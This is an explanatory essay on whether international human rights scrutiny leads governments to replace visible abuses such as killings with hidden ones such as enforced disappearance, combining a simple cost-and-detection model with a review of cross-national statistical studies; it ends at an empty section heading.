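# Switching from Visible to Hidden Violations under International Scrutiny

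## What counts as switching from visible to hidden violations

A government that shoots its opponents and leaves the bodies in the street also leaves evidence of how and where they died, and often a witness. Another government sends men in plain clothes to take away its opponents, who never come home, and its ministers deny all knowledge of them. The relatives have no body, no date of death and no official who admits to the arrest. The second government may kill as many people as the first, but outsiders will find it much harder to accuse.

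Human rights researchers have long asked whether international criticism drives governments from open killing toward disappearance. In The Conversation's *Forced disappearances are on the rise*, a political scientist who has studied the pattern statistically writes that fear of scrutiny has driven this shift and that most disappearance cases remain unsolved. By September 2017, the UN's working group on disappearances had 45,120 active cases from 91 states. Other researchers doubt that criticism is the cause. In *Testing for Negative Spillovers*, Strezhnev, Kelley and Simmons (2020) re-examined two prominent findings of this kind and judged the evidence weak in both.

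Three claims are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that governments could switch to hidden abuse when critics watch them. The second is that some governments have switched for that reason. The third, by far the hardest to establish, is that the switch cancels whatever good the criticism did.

### Who watches governments, and what criticism costs them

Scrutiny means outside monitoring or criticism by other states, international bodies, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) or the press. Naming and shaming is a harsher form of scrutiny, in which critics publicly identify a violator and condemn its conduct in order to change it.

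The Human Rights Council, which has 47 elected member states, is the United Nations' main political forum for human rights. The UN created it in 2006 to replace the Commission on Human Rights, after Secretary-General Kofi Annan complained that politics decided which countries the Commission took up. The reform also introduced the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), in which other states examine every UN member's record about every four and a half years. Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, describes how a review runs. At least five months beforehand, the government submits its own report, and UN bodies and outside groups supply two further sets of material. The government's delegation then spends three and a half hours answering questions and receiving recommendations. An outcome report records which recommendations the government accepted, and the next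 review starts from that record. Over the first two rounds, states issued 57,966 recommendations in 387 reviews, or about 150 per review.

Governments can easily accept recommendations without carrying them out. In 2021 Tajikistan accepted 172 of the 234 it received and only "noted" the other 62. By its next review in November 2026, conditions had worsened sharply and the government had failed to carry out key recommendations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Tajikistan* (2026).

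Treaty bodies are committees of independent experts that monitor whether states comply with a particular human rights treaty, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. FIACAT's *Factsheet UPR* contrasts them with the UPR, where the reviewers are governments with their own diplomatic interests.

NGOs and journalists supply much of the information used in international scrutiny and much of the publicity. Human Rights Watch's *Civil Society Call for Scrutiny of United States' Rights Record* (2026) reports that rights groups made 192 submissions for the United States' latest review alone. Groups also run their own campaigns, and their targets are not always the worst offenders. *Sticks and Stones*, Hafner-Burton's 2008 study of shaming in 145 countries, notes that Amnesty International's ten most intense campaigns in 2000 targeted only three of the eleven countries with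 the worst scores for political terror. Britain and the United States were also among the ten targets.

None of these critics can fine a government or arrest its ministers, but according to Schmidt they can embarrass officials in front of their peers, connect local activists with foreign diplomats, and push human rights up the agenda at home. He found that a UPR review increases Google searches on human rights topics in the country reviewed. Newspapers in Burma covered the country's 2011 review at length despite heavy censorship. Money can also be at stake. Mark, Filippov and Cingranelli (2024) report in *CIRIGHTS* that donor governments and the World Bank consider human rights scores in their decisions.

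A government can also refuse to take part in a review. The United States missed its UN human rights review in November 2025 and again on 10 November 2026, which no other country has done, and the UN has few sanctions for this, according to Texas Public Radio's *U.S. boycotts U.N. human rights review for second year running* (2026). The Council rescheduled the review for January 2027. A boycott is open non-cooperation, and outsiders can't tell from it whether the abuses under discussion have changed form.

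### Substitution, and four things that resemble it

Substitution means that a government reduces one violation because it is under scrutiny, and increases a different violation that serves the same purpose. Strezhnev and colleagues call this counteraction, and they are strict about cause and effect. The government must first improve on the right that its critics targeted, and the worsening elsewhere must follow from that improvement. Suppose a government stops jailing dissidents after a UN resolution and has its security service abduct them instead. That is substitution. If jailings and abductions both rise during an uprising, it is not, even if a UN resolution happened to arrive in the middle. (This requirement is also what makes the claim so hard to establish from national statistics.)

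The abuse that a government substitutes for another can itself be visible. Hafner-Burton suggests that some rulers hold elections under foreign pressure and then use killings or beatings to undo the effect, and beating up the opposition is a visible violation. Switching from visible to hidden violations is therefore a special case of substitution, in which outsiders are unlikely to detect the new violation or cannot attribute it to the people responsible.

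Displacement is the concept closest to switching, but the violation stays the same and moves to a place or time that nobody is monitoring. In Ghana, Nahomi Ichino and Matthias Schündeln studied observers who watched for irregularities in voter registration, and found that the same kind of cheating, excess registrations, shifted to areas without observers. Strezhnev and colleagues treat such cases as a failure of monitoring rather than as a new harm. That seems right if all of the cheating moves, but if only some of it does, the monitoring partly succeeded.

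Backlash is an open and defiant worsening of conduct in response to criticism. Leaders who stir up a backlash often want their defiance to be seen, whereas officials who switch to hidden violations want critics to believe that things are improving. Schmidt's example of backlash is Equatorial Guinea, where the authorities arrested LGBT activists after the country's UPR review. His source is a US State Department document whose title phrases the link to the review as a question, so the example illustrates backlash but doesn't establish that the review caused the arrests.

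Trade-offs result from scarce resources and involve no intent to deceive. A ministry that pays for prison inspectors out of the clinic budget may end up with better prisons and worse clinics, though neither the ministry nor its foreign critics wanted the clinics to get worse. The legal scholar Eric Posner has similarly argued that human rights obligations interfere with governments' efforts to improve welfare. Strezhnev and colleagues reply that most rights and most kinds of welfare support each other, and that they have seen little systematic evidence of the trade-off.

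The remaining case is plain concealment, in which a government hides evidence of abuse without changing its conduct. Schmidt found that governments create fewer truth commissions (official inquiries into past abuses) when the UPR reviews them, and he reads this as an effort to keep incriminating material from surfacing. A government that avoids an inquiry has not replaced one abuse with another.

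The difference between concealment and substitution is large for victims. If a government only conceals its abuses, nobody is safer. If it substitutes one abuse for another, fewer people suffer the original abuse and more suffer the replacement, which may be milder or worse. A foreign observer might be unable to distinguish concealment, substitution and real reform, because reports of visible abuse fall in all three cases.

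### Four ways to make abuse harder to see

A government that wants to keep repressing people with less exposure can change the type of abuse, the technique, the agent or the location.

A switch from killing to disappearance is the clearest case of substitution, because human rights law and the main datasets both treat the two as separate types of violation.

A state can keep committing the same type of violation but switch to techniques that leave no traces. In his 2007 book on torture, Darius Rejali argued that good monitoring led interrogators to adopt stealthy methods, even or especially in democracies. Whether this counts as substitution depends on how finely one divides violations, since anyone who treats torture as a single category will see no switch. Strezhnev and colleagues nonetheless discuss Rejali's work as a leading account of counteraction, though they add that he comes closer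 to saying that monitoring failed than that it did net harm.

Changing the agent means having people outside the state, such as a militia or a criminal gang, commit the violations. This gives the state less legal protection than one might expect. According to *Dealing with Uncertainty*, a chapter on the search for disappeared people, a disappearance carried out by people with no formal tie to the state can still be an enforced disappearance if the state acquiesced. However, the acquiescence has to be proved.

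Displacement means changing only where a violation happens. Officials may move detainees to a secret site, to a province that reporters cannot enter, or into another country's custody. A transfer abroad may put the prison beyond the reach of domestic inspectors and courts, but it does not guarantee secrecy. Human Rights Watch accuses the United States of having sent Venezuelan men to torture in El Salvador's prisons, which it could do only because it knew about the transfers.

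These methods hide either the act or the government's link to it. Torture that leaves no marks hides the act. Everyone may know which police station held the prisoner, but a doctor finds no injuries to photograph. When masked gunmen kill a union leader at noon, the whole town knows about the killing, but the gunmen's link to the government is hidden. Officials can then blame criminals or rogue officers. The Human Rights Measurement Initiative's *CPR Methodology Guide 2020* (2022) notes that when abuse by government agents comes to light, states often say either that it was necessary or that nobody authorised it.

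Enforced disappearance can hide both. The UN convention against it, as EarthRights quotes it, makes secrecy part of the crime, which consists of a detention "followed by a refusal to acknowledge the deprivation of liberty" or by concealment of the person's fate or whereabouts. The secrecy is seldom complete, since the family knows that someone has gone and may know who came to the door. But they usually lack proof of custody and of what happened afterwards, and without it a prosecutor has very little to take to court.

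### How researchers score the abuses

Most of the statistical work on switching concerns physical integrity rights, which are the rights not to be killed extrajudicially, tortured, disappeared or imprisoned for political reasons by the state. The usual data are the Cingranelli-Richards (CIRI) scores and their successor, CIRIGHTS, which go back to 1981. Mark and colleagues explain that at least two people independently read published annual reports on a country, score each right by written rules, and then reconcile their scores. They rely chiefly on the US State Department's reports and, for some rights, also use Amnesty International's.

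Each of the four rights gets a score from 0 to 2. According to QoG's *Prevalence of Enforced Disappearance*, a score of 0 means that disappearances occurred frequently, 1 that they occurred occasionally, and 2 that they did not occur or that nobody reported any. The four scores add up to an index from 0 to 8.

Studies score the index in opposite directions. In the original data, a higher score means more respect for rights, as QoG's *Physical Integrity Rights* confirms. Hafner-Burton reversed the scale, so in her study 0 means no violations and 8 means widespread terror. A positive coefficient therefore means more respect for rights on the original scale but more violations on hers, and a reader who doesn't check which scale a study uses could get the result backwards.

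The index can also fail to show a switch to hidden abuse. Suppose a government kills frequently (0), causes no disappearances (2), and scores 1 each for torture and political imprisonment, for a total of 4. If it cuts killings to the "occasional" level (1) and begins to make people disappear occasionally (1), the total is still 4, and the index alone won't reveal the switch. If the disappearances never reach the annual reports, the scorers will leave that item at 2 and the total will rise to 5, so the switch will look like progress. Mark and colleagues find that freedom from disappearance is on average among the best-respected rights and freedom from torture among the worst, and some of that gap may be due to what the reports capture.

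### The same question about frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them face criticism from journalists, academics, campaign groups, legislators, government testing bodies and sometimes their own former staff. A company criticized for its public releases might respond by using an equally capable model only inside the firm, or by moving the work into a classified military project or to another country. It is less clear that this would be a switch to a hidden *violation*. Nearly every government officially accepts that torture and enforced disappearance are wrong, and treaties define both. No comparable list of prohibited acts binds AI developers worldwide. Much of what critics object to is legal, and they often judge a company by its own published policy or by their own view of how much risk is tolerable. Some critics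 would even count holding back a release as the right response. An unreleased model is harder for outsiders to examine, but whether keeping it in-house is wrong depends on what the company does with it and on a standard that people in the field still dispute.

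## When switching pays: a model of tactics, detection and penalties

Abusing people in secret takes more effort than abusing them openly, so a government has a reason to do it only if critics can penalize it for the abuses they find. A small model can help show how heavy the penalty must be before secrecy is worthwhile, and how much of the good done by criticism the switch to secrecy then undoes.

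### The switching rule

Suppose a government can silence an opponent either by having him shot in public (the visible tactic) or by making him disappear (the hidden tactic). The operating cost per victim, which covers staff, time and equipment, is c_v for the visible tactic and c_h for the hidden one. The hidden tactic usually costs more. Aguilar and Kovras (2018), in *Explaining disappearances as a tool of political terror*, describe systematic disappearance as slow and expensive because it takes trained agents, intelligence and close coordination between branches of the state. They think this is one reason why military regimes, which already have such resources, are more likely to use it.

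Outsiders detect a visible abuse and attribute it to the government with probability p_v, and a hidden one with probability p_h. When they do, the government suffers a penalty F, which is the same for both tactics in the model. F might be lost aid, trade or investment, or a trial for the officers years later, after the regime has fallen.

The full expected cost of a visible abuse is then c_v + p_vF, and that of a hidden abuse is c_h + p_hF. A government that picks the cheaper tactic will hide its abuses when c_h + p_hF is less than c_v + p_vF. Rearranging gives the switching rule:

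(p_v − p_h)F > c_h − c_v

The left side is the expected penalty per victim that the government avoids by hiding its violations. The right side is the extra operating cost of secrecy. The term p_v − p_h is the detection gap. If this gap is zero, no penalty, however large, can cause a switch, because a larger F raises the expected penalty for both tactics by the same amount.

Treaties can raise F. According to The Conversation, governments that join the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights invite closer scrutiny, which makes obvious killings a liability. But F varies greatly between governments. Aguilar and Kovras argue that leaders who don't need foreign money or military support have less reason to conceal their crimes. In the model, their F is close to zero, so they keep killing openly however large the detection gap is.

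The probabilities in the rule are the ones officials believe, even if those beliefs are wrong. According to an anthropologist whom Aguilar and Kovras quote, officers in Argentina hid the corpses because they thought nobody could prosecute them without a body. Courts in Argentina and Chile have since indicted or convicted many military leaders over disappearances, so the Argentine officers may have underestimated p_h.

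### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Let c_v = 2, c_h = 3, p_v = 0.8, p_h = 0.2 and F = 5. Suppose also that the government has 100 opponents, and that the value it places on silencing each one is spread evenly from 0 to 10. It abuses an opponent whenever that value exceeds the lowest full cost of any tactic, so the number of abuses is 100 minus 10 times that cost.

Without scrutiny there is no penalty, so a visible abuse costs the government 2 and a hidden one costs 3. The government commits 80 abuses, all visible. With scrutiny, a visible abuse costs 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6, and the government would commit 40 if it had no hidden tactic. But a hidden abuse costs only 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 4, so the government switches and commits 60, all hidden.

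| Situation | Full cost, visible | Full cost, hidden | Abuses | Abuses outsiders detect, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scrutiny | 2 | 3 | 80 visible | 64 |
| Scrutiny, no hidden tactic available | 6 | none | 40 visible | 32 |
| Scrutiny, hidden tactic available | 6 | 4 | 60 hidden | 12 |
| Scrutiny, p_h raised to 0.7 | 6 | 6.5 | 40 visible | 32 |

The offset share is the fraction of the potential reduction in abuse from scrutiny that is lost because a hidden substitute exists. Without that substitute, scrutiny would have prevented 40 abuses. It prevented 20, so the offset share is half, but total abuse still fell by a quarter.

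Of the original 80 victims, scrutiny spares 20. Another 20 disappear who would have been spared if the government had been unable to hide its violations. The remaining 40 are victims either way, and the switch changes only how they suffer. Someone who looked only at these 40 would conclude that criticism had merely led the government to hide its killings.

The last column of the table assumes that outsiders already detected the same proportions of abuse before scrutiny, but that detection then had no consequences. Detected abuse drops by 81 percent, from 64 to 12, while real abuse drops by 25 percent. Detected abuse is also lower with the switch (12) than without it (32), although 50 percent more people are abused.

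In this example, the government switches to hidden abuse when 0.6F exceeds 1, or when F is above about 1.67. Raising p_h to 0.7 shrinks the detection gap to 0.1 and raises that threshold to 10, so at F = 5 the government returns to visible abuse and commits 40 abuses. If p_h rises only to 0.4, the government still hides everything, but each hidden abuse now costs it 5, so the total falls to 50 and the offset share falls to a quarter. At F = 5, the government no longer gains from switching once p_h reaches 0.6.

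### Can a switch cancel the whole benefit?

In the basic model, scrutiny can't increase total abuse. Before scrutiny, the government killed openly because that tactic had the lowest cost, 2. Once F is positive, open killing also costs more than 2, as the hidden tactic always did. If demand for abuse falls as its cost rises, total abuse must therefore fall. Even with perfect secrecy (p_h = 0), the hidden tactic would have a full cost of 3, and the government would commit 70 abuses, down from 80.

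When demand is a straight line, as it is here, the offset share has a simple formula:

offset share = [(p_v − p_h)F − (c_h − c_v)] / p_vF

The numerator is what the government saves by switching, and the denominator is what scrutiny would have added to the cost of open abuse. With the example's numbers, the offset share is 2 divided by 4, or 50 percent. The formula holds as long as the government would still commit some visible abuses if it could not hide them. Doubling F to 10 raises the offset share to 62.5 percent but reduces the number of abuses from 60 to 50. The share can rise without scrutiny doing more harm because it measures how far results fall short of what scrutiny could have achieved against a government that could not hide its abuses.

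So the claim that switching cancels the good done by scrutiny needs an assumption from outside the basic model. One possibility is that a hidden abuse does more harm than a visible one. Aguilar and Kovras describe how a disappearance leaves relatives unable to find or mourn the missing person, a condition psychologists call ambiguous loss. If one hidden abuse did a third more harm than one visible abuse, 60 hidden abuses would be as bad as 80 visible ones, and the gain from scrutiny would disappear. If it did twice the harm, scrutiny would have increased the total harm by half. There is no agreed way to compare these harms, and a reader who thinks death is the main harm in both cases may put the ratio close to one.

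The other possible cause is a rise in the demand for repression. deMeritt (2016) reviews some forty years of research in *The Strategic Use of State Repression and Political Violence* and reports, as one of the review's two firmest findings, that governments repress when they face internal dissent. If foreign condemnation brought more protesters into the streets, the government might want more abuse at any given cost. In the example, 20 extra abuses at every cost level would bring the total back to 80. The protests and the government's reaction to them would then be the cause of the lost benefit, which could occur without any hidden tactic.

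### A secret killing may not do the same job

The model also treats the two tactics as equally useful to the government, which is doubtful. A government that shoots a union leader in the main square frightens several thousand other people, an effect it loses if everyone takes his death for a car accident. Aguilar and Kovras make a similar point about Stalin's camps, deportations and executions, arguing that such violence must be visible and plainly the state's own to legitimise the regime's power.

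To allow for this, one can add the lost intimidation to the right side of the switching rule. In the example, hiding saves the government 3 per victim in penalties but costs 1 more to carry out, so switching is no longer worthwhile if secrecy also loses the government more than 2 in intimidation.

Disappearance may sacrifice very little intimidation, though, since local people can often guess what outsiders cannot prove. Aguilar and Kovras argue that in Chile this uncertainty spread terror through society at large and demobilised it. Because the penalty depends on what outsiders can establish, a tactic that frightens local people without giving outsiders proof serves a government better than killing that is secret from everyone. That may be why disappearance, rather than the faked accident, is the standard example in writing about hidden repression.

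### Substitutes and complements

The idea that people shift their effort according to what others measure has a well-known source in economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how an employer should pay a worker who has several tasks when only some of them can be measured. In one of their examples, opponents of a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. A factory worker on piece rates may likewise make more goods of worse quality, or wear out the machines.

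Their main result is that the right reward for a measured task depends on how well the employer can measure the others. Let B1 be the value to the employer of a little more measured work and B2 the value of a little more unmeasured work. Let C12 be the amount by which extra effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and C22 the rate at which the marginal cost of the unmeasured task rises with effort on that task. The best reward is then proportional to

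B1 − B2(C12/C22)

The ratio C12/C22 is the unmeasured work that the employer loses for each extra unit of measured work. If the two tasks compete strongly for the worker's attention, C12 is large and the best reward is small, and can even be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing a remodel on time. The builder would work faster but be careless in ways that no contract could specify.

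Critics of a government are in a similar position when they penalise the abuses they can see. Suppose hidden abuse is twice as harmful as visible abuse. With the example's other numbers, a penalty F just under 1.67 limits the government to about 67 visible abuses. A slightly heavier penalty makes it switch to hidden abuse, which nearly doubles the total harm, and the harm doesn't fall back to its earlier level until F passes about 18. A critic who could choose the penalty would therefore want it either mild or very severe. In practice, F depends on the combined actions of many states, campaigners, journalists and courts, so no critic sets it, and none of them knows where the threshold lies. The argument for muted criticism also depends entirely on hidden abuse being more harmful. If the two kinds are equally harmful, a heavier penalty never increases the total harm.

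The analogy with employment is imperfect. A teacher neglects creative writing because her hours are limited, but a government has no fixed amount of abuse to divide among tactics. Its tactics are connected because they serve the same purpose, so once it has jailed an opponent, it gains little by also abducting him. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who passed test answers to her pupils in 1989. She falsified the measurement instead of moving effort between tasks, so her case is closer to concealment than to substitution.

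If C12 is negative in their formula, the tasks are instead complements. Doing more of one makes the other easier, so rewarding the measured task improves both. Repressive tactics could easily be complements, since the same secret police unit may arrest, torture and kill, using the same cars, cells and informers. If foreign pressure leads a government to disband that unit, visible and hidden abuse will both fall. Aguilar and Kovras cite an argument by Fariss and Schnakenberg that allows for either relation, because tactics give leaders overlapping benefits, which favours substitution, but using one tactic can also make the others easier or harder.

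A variant of the model shows how strong the substitution has to be. Let the government use both tactics at once, and let each additional abuse of one kind raise the marginal cost of that tactic by 1 and the marginal cost of the other tactic by g. The cost here includes the fact that a second tactic is less useful when the first has already done the work. If g is positive the tactics are substitutes, and if it is negative they are complements. (It must lie between −1 and 1 for the government to settle on a stable mix.) When the government chooses the mix that suits it best, a heavier penalty increases hidden abuse only if

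g > p_h / p_v

If the chance of detection is 0.2 for hidden abuse (p_h) and 0.8 for visible abuse, g has to exceed 0.25. Weak substitution isn't enough, because scrutiny also makes hidden abuse somewhat riskier, which discourages it. If p_h rises to 0.7, g has to exceed 0.875, so the two tactics have to be nearly interchangeable.

The fact that killings and disappearances rise in the same years is not enough to determine g. They would rise together if the tactics were complements, but also if the tactics were substitutes and an uprising had increased the demand for both.

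### Do governments have anything left to switch to?

A sceptic might say that governments already use their most efficient tactic. If disappearances served a regime better than shootings, it would already be making people disappear, and a UN resolution would not give it any new options.

As the sceptic says, the government in the model begins with open killing because it is the less burdensome tactic. But which tactic is least burdensome depends on the penalty, and scrutiny changes the penalty. It does follow from the objection that the government moves to a tactic it liked less before, which is why the offset share in the basic model stays below one.

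There is also some evidence that governments change tactics when circumstances change. Moore (2000), in *The Repression of Dissent*, modelled how a state responds to protest and tested the model on Peru and Sri Lanka from 1955 to 1991. He argued that governments switch from repression to accommodation, or the reverse, when their current response fails to stop dissent. His statistical results fitted this pattern in both countries. The study supports the general idea that governments choose among tactics and drop those that aren't working. But it doesn't show them moving from visible to hidden abuse, and the pressure came from domestic opponents rather than foreign critics.

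In Moore's menu of tactics, a government can also make concessions instead of using either kind of violence. deMeritt lists the release of political prisoners, amnesties, negotiations and bringing opponents into the political system, and explains that governments usually prefer repression because they lose less by it. Scrutiny reduces that advantage. In the worked example, the government no longer finds it worthwhile to abuse 20 of its opponents, so it must either tolerate them or come to terms with them.

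The objection applies more to particular governments than to the theory. A government that already fears its own courts or newspapers may have switched to hidden abuse long ago. If domestic critics alone imposed a penalty of 2 in the example, the government would already be committing 66 hidden abuses, and foreign criticism that raised F to 5 would reduce these to 60 without any switch. Another government may lack the means for secrecy. If c_h were 6 instead of 3, a hidden abuse would have a total cost of 7, compared with 6 for a visible one, so the government would stay with visible abuse. A government is therefore most likely to switch if it has a capable security service and the penalty it faces for exposure suddenly rises from low to high.

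Most governments also use several tactics at once, because secrecy is harder with some victims than with others. Officers can easily abduct a student from a village at night, but a newspaper editor with foreign friends is much harder to abduct secretly. If the extra cost of secrecy ranged evenly from 0 to 6 across opponents, a saving of 3 in expected penalties would outweigh that cost for half of them. A researcher would then see a change in the mix of abuses, which is harder to distinguish from ordinary variation than a sudden and complete change of method.

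Finally, the model assumes a single decision-maker. In real governments, as deMeritt points out, leaders give the orders and soldiers, police or militias carry them out with some discretion. An officer who fears prosecution may refuse to carry out a killing, or may hide one that his minister would have been willing to admit. After a minister orders the shooting to stop, a local commander may begin abducting people on his own initiative. When deMeritt reviewed the research in 2016, she found no settled empirical patterns in how governments choose among repressive tactics.

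## Cross-national statistics on shaming, treaties and changes in abuse

If a government switches from one abuse to another after critics condemn it, its annual human rights score for the first abuse should improve and its score for the second should get worse, provided the reports behind the scores record the second abuse. Political scientists have looked for this pattern in data on most of the world's countries. Some measured scrutiny as publicity, others as treaty membership or as UN resolutions on particular abuses, and these choices limit what they can conclude about hiding.

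### Publicity and abuse in 145 countries

In 2008, when the evidence was mostly anecdotal, Hafner-Burton asked whether governments shamed by outsiders ignore the criticism, reform, or commit more abuse. She gave two reasons why abuse could increase. Publicity may embolden a ruler's opponents, so that he cracks down before they can organise further. It may also tempt armed groups to stage attacks big enough to attract the world's attention, and the government then responds with more repression. In both cases the government has more reason to use repression, and the explanation doesn't depend on anyone hiding abuse.

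She measured shaming in three ways. For NGOs, she counted more than 13,000 Amnesty International press releases and background reports by country and year. Iran's count for 2000 is 19, from eight press releases and eleven background reports. For the press, she averaged the number of articles in *Newsweek* and *The Economist* that used the words "human rights" about a country. For the UN, she recorded whether the Commission on Human Rights passed a resolution condemning the country that year. A combined index from 0 to 3 counts how many of these sources shamed the country. She considered the index her most important measure, because criticism from only one source is more likely to reflect that organisation's politics.

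She tested two outcomes, both scored so that higher is worse. The first is the reversed physical integrity index, which she calls political terror. It runs from 0 to 8, with data from 1981. The second is a score from Freedom House, an American research organisation, for violations of political rights such as fair elections and party competition. It runs from 0 to 6, with data from 1975.

In outline, her model for a country in a given year is:

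abuse = constant + b × shaming last year + earlier abuse + other conditions + year effect + error

The coefficient b is the change in the abuse score that follows one extra unit of shaming, comparing countries that are alike on the model's other variables. The model has to include earlier abuse because abusive governments attract more shaming and also tend to stay abusive. Hafner-Burton included three earlier years for terror and one for political rights, and also controlled for treaty ratification, democracy, income per head, population, civil war and war between states. The year effect accounts for anything that affected all countries at once.

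The coefficient (b) on the Amnesty measure is 0.015 for terror. This estimate is small but statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so far from zero. The Amnesty measure is a logarithm, so a tenfold increase in documents, such as from 5 to 50, adds about 2.3 units, which predicts a rise in terror of 0.035 points the next year on a scale of 8. Some of the increase carries over from year to year, so if Amnesty kept up the higher output indefinitely, the model implies an eventual rise of about 0.15 points. Moving from the least to the most intense campaign in the data predicts a rise of 0.1 points in the first year, compared with 0.29 for a civil war.

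The terror estimates for media coverage, UN resolutions and the combined index are also positive, but they are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. For political rights, the four estimates range from 0.000 to −0.045. The negative ones point to fewer violations, but none of them is significant.

Hafner-Burton then split terror into its four components, each scored from 0 to 2, and used the combined index as her measure of shaming. She ran the analysis first as an ordinary regression and then as an ordered probit, a model designed for outcomes that fall into a few ranked categories. (The sizes of the two sets of estimates are not comparable.)

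| Abuse | Ordinary regression | Ordered probit |
|---|---|---|
| Torture | 0.047 (p = 0.006) | 0.130 (p = 0.004) |
| Disappearance | 0.029 (p = 0.017) | 0.147 (p < 0.001) |
| Killing | positive, not significant | 0.097 (p = 0.051) |
| Political imprisonment | positive, not significant | not among the significant results |

The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if shaming made no difference. In the ordinary regression, a country shamed by all three sources would score 0.09 points higher on disappearances the next year than one shamed by none.

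All the abuses move in the same direction, which fits better with tactics that are complements, or with a greater demand for repression, than with a switch to hidden abuse. If governments were replacing open killing with disappearance, the killing estimate should be negative, but it is positive in both models. The rows for torture and disappearance could suggest a switch if read alone.

The trade-off Hafner-Burton proposes, between holding elections and terrorising voters, doesn't involve a hidden violation. Her measures of shaming also don't record which abuse critics condemned, so an Amnesty report on torture counts the same as one on arrests. She therefore can't check whether governments improved on the particular right they were shamed for violating, which a strict test of substitution requires.

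### How well the pattern holds up

The pattern of better political rights and more terror looks stronger in some of Hafner-Burton's further tests. She estimates that five years after shaming, terror is 0.206 points higher (p = 0.012) and political rights violations are 0.071 points lower (p = 0.055). At ten years, both estimates keep their signs but neither is significant. Controlling for economic sanctions, or for the few countries that receive the most publicity, made little difference.

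She also analyzed regions separately, using forty countries with complete data from 1984 to 2000. After shaming, terror rose in the Americas (0.157), Asia (0.199) and the Middle East (0.223), while violations of political rights fell in the Americas and Asia. She then gave each country its own baseline, so that the model compared each country only with itself over time. The terror estimate for the Americas grew to 0.310, but those for Asia and the Middle East were no longer significant, and neither was any regional estimate for political rights. So at least in this smaller sample, the improvement in political rights depends on comparing different countries. Comparing Chile with itself in another year is more convincing than comparing it with Saudi Arabia, though seventeen years may be too short to show slow changes in political institutions.

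Critics may shame countries because they expect trouble there, in which case abuse would have risen even without the shaming. To deal with this, Hafner-Burton used instrumental variables, factors that affect how much shaming a country receives but should have no other effect on its abuses. Her instruments for the terror model were the size of the armed forces and how often the government failed to vote in the UN General Assembly. The first is questionable, since a large army can affect repression directly. Both also predicted shaming too weakly to pass the usual test, and she advises particular caution about the terror results. The estimate for terror was 0.166, but its margin of error was so wide that the true effect could easily be zero. For political rights, she had stronger instruments and estimated a fall in violations of 0.123, just short of statistical significance.

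Democracies did no better than other countries after shaming. In the model with treaty effects, shaming appears to have reduced political rights violations only in countries that hadn't ratified. The estimated effect is −0.075 for those countries and about zero for countries that had ratified, because ratification adds 0.084. Shamed countries that had ratified the UN Convention against Torture were more likely than other shamed countries to kill more people afterwards (0.076, p = 0.004). If that result reflects a choice of tactics at all, governments switched from torture, which officials can usually hide, to killing, which is harder to hide.

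Hafner-Burton offers two explanations for why terror worsens while political rights improve, and says that she cannot distinguish between them with her statistics. Governments may deliberately use terror to undo the effect of a reform, or they may lack the capacity to prevent it. A president can pass an election law fairly quickly, but he may have little control over police officers, prison guards or armed groups in distant provinces.

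She finds evidence of both strategy and lack of capacity in Nigeria. General Sani Abacha, who seized power in 1993, had the novelist Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other campaigners hanged in 1995, despite pressure from America and Europe. As criticism mounted, he commissioned a book and video to defend Nigeria's image. His government held local elections and made small improvements to political rights while it terrorised citizens to keep them from the polls. Olusegun Obasanjo, who was later elected president, opened public investigations into past abuses and dismissed senior military officers. Yet almost 1,000 people died within a few months of the transition, mainly in ethnic and local fighting that he could not stop. Abacha's conduct fits the strategic explanation, and Obasanjo's record fits the lack of capacity. Neither shows a move from open to secret violence, and Abacha's government also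 shot demonstrators in the street.

Hafner-Burton warns that cause and effect are hard to establish. She credits the political scientist James Fearon with an alternative reading, that countries may use more terror after shaming but less than they would have used without it. She also acknowledges that the reports behind the scores may distort the results. Strezhnev and colleagues later judged her evidence for counteraction weak.

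### Ratifying the covenant

Unlike a shaming campaign, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights commits governments that ratify it to regular monitoring by its committee, and in some countries domestic judges can apply it. If monitors and judges can prove open killings but not secret ones, ratification might lead governments to favour disappearance.

Hafner-Burton's tables contain some indirect evidence on this because she controlled for ratification of the covenant. In the model with Amnesty's publicity, ratification is associated with a terror score 0.136 points higher the next year. In the other three models, the estimates are around 0.1 and not significant. In the forty-country sample, parties to the covenant had more terror (0.230) and fewer violations of political rights (−0.196), but neither result was significant once each country had its own baseline, so both may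 reflect the kinds of government that ratify. The terror score also adds up all four abuses, so it can't show whether disappearances replaced killings.

Lupu (2013), in *Best Evidence*, explains why a treaty might restrain some abuses more than others. He argues that independent domestic courts help to enforce human rights treaties, but that even independent judges may lack the usable evidence they need to meet the standard of proof. If a minister closes a newspaper, the order itself may be enough evidence. Physical integrity cases are harder to prove, because the witnesses are often prisoners or police officers and a criminal conviction demands strong proof. Lupu therefore expected courts to use the covenant to protect freedoms such as speech and assembly, but to be much less able to prevent killing and torture.

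Disappearance is an extreme case of this information problem. In terms of the earlier model, ratification raises the penalty F for anything a court can prove but does little to raise p_h, the chance that anyone will prove a hidden abuse. The detection gap stays wide, so an officer who fears prosecution has a reason to prefer abduction to shooting. That incentive is not yet evidence that officers act on it. However, Lupu's results on disappearances are the second of the two findings that Strezhnev and colleagues re-examined as possible cases of substitution.

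Governments also choose whether to ratify, which makes it difficult to compare parties with non-parties. A government may ratify because it already respects rights, or because it has a bad reputation to repair. In another 2013 article, Lupu tried to correct for this with a technique first used to infer US legislators' preferences from their votes. He used it to estimate how inclined each government was to cooperate with others in general and to join particular types of treaty. Then, using propensity score matching, he paired each government that ratified with one that seemed about as likely to ratify but did not, and compared their later conduct.

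After this correction, Lupu found no evidence that treaties make human rights worse, according to *Human Rights Treaties are Like Virginity Pledges, Part Deux*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. After reading Lupu's article, the blogger called their own earlier, more pessimistic conclusion about treaties overstated. The correction also matters for switching, because if the governments that ratify are the ones that would have turned to disappearance anyway, disappearances will be more common among parties even though the treaty did not cause them. However, matching can only account for preferences that show up in a government's treaty record, which does not reveal a plan to hide bodies.

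### From killings to disappearances

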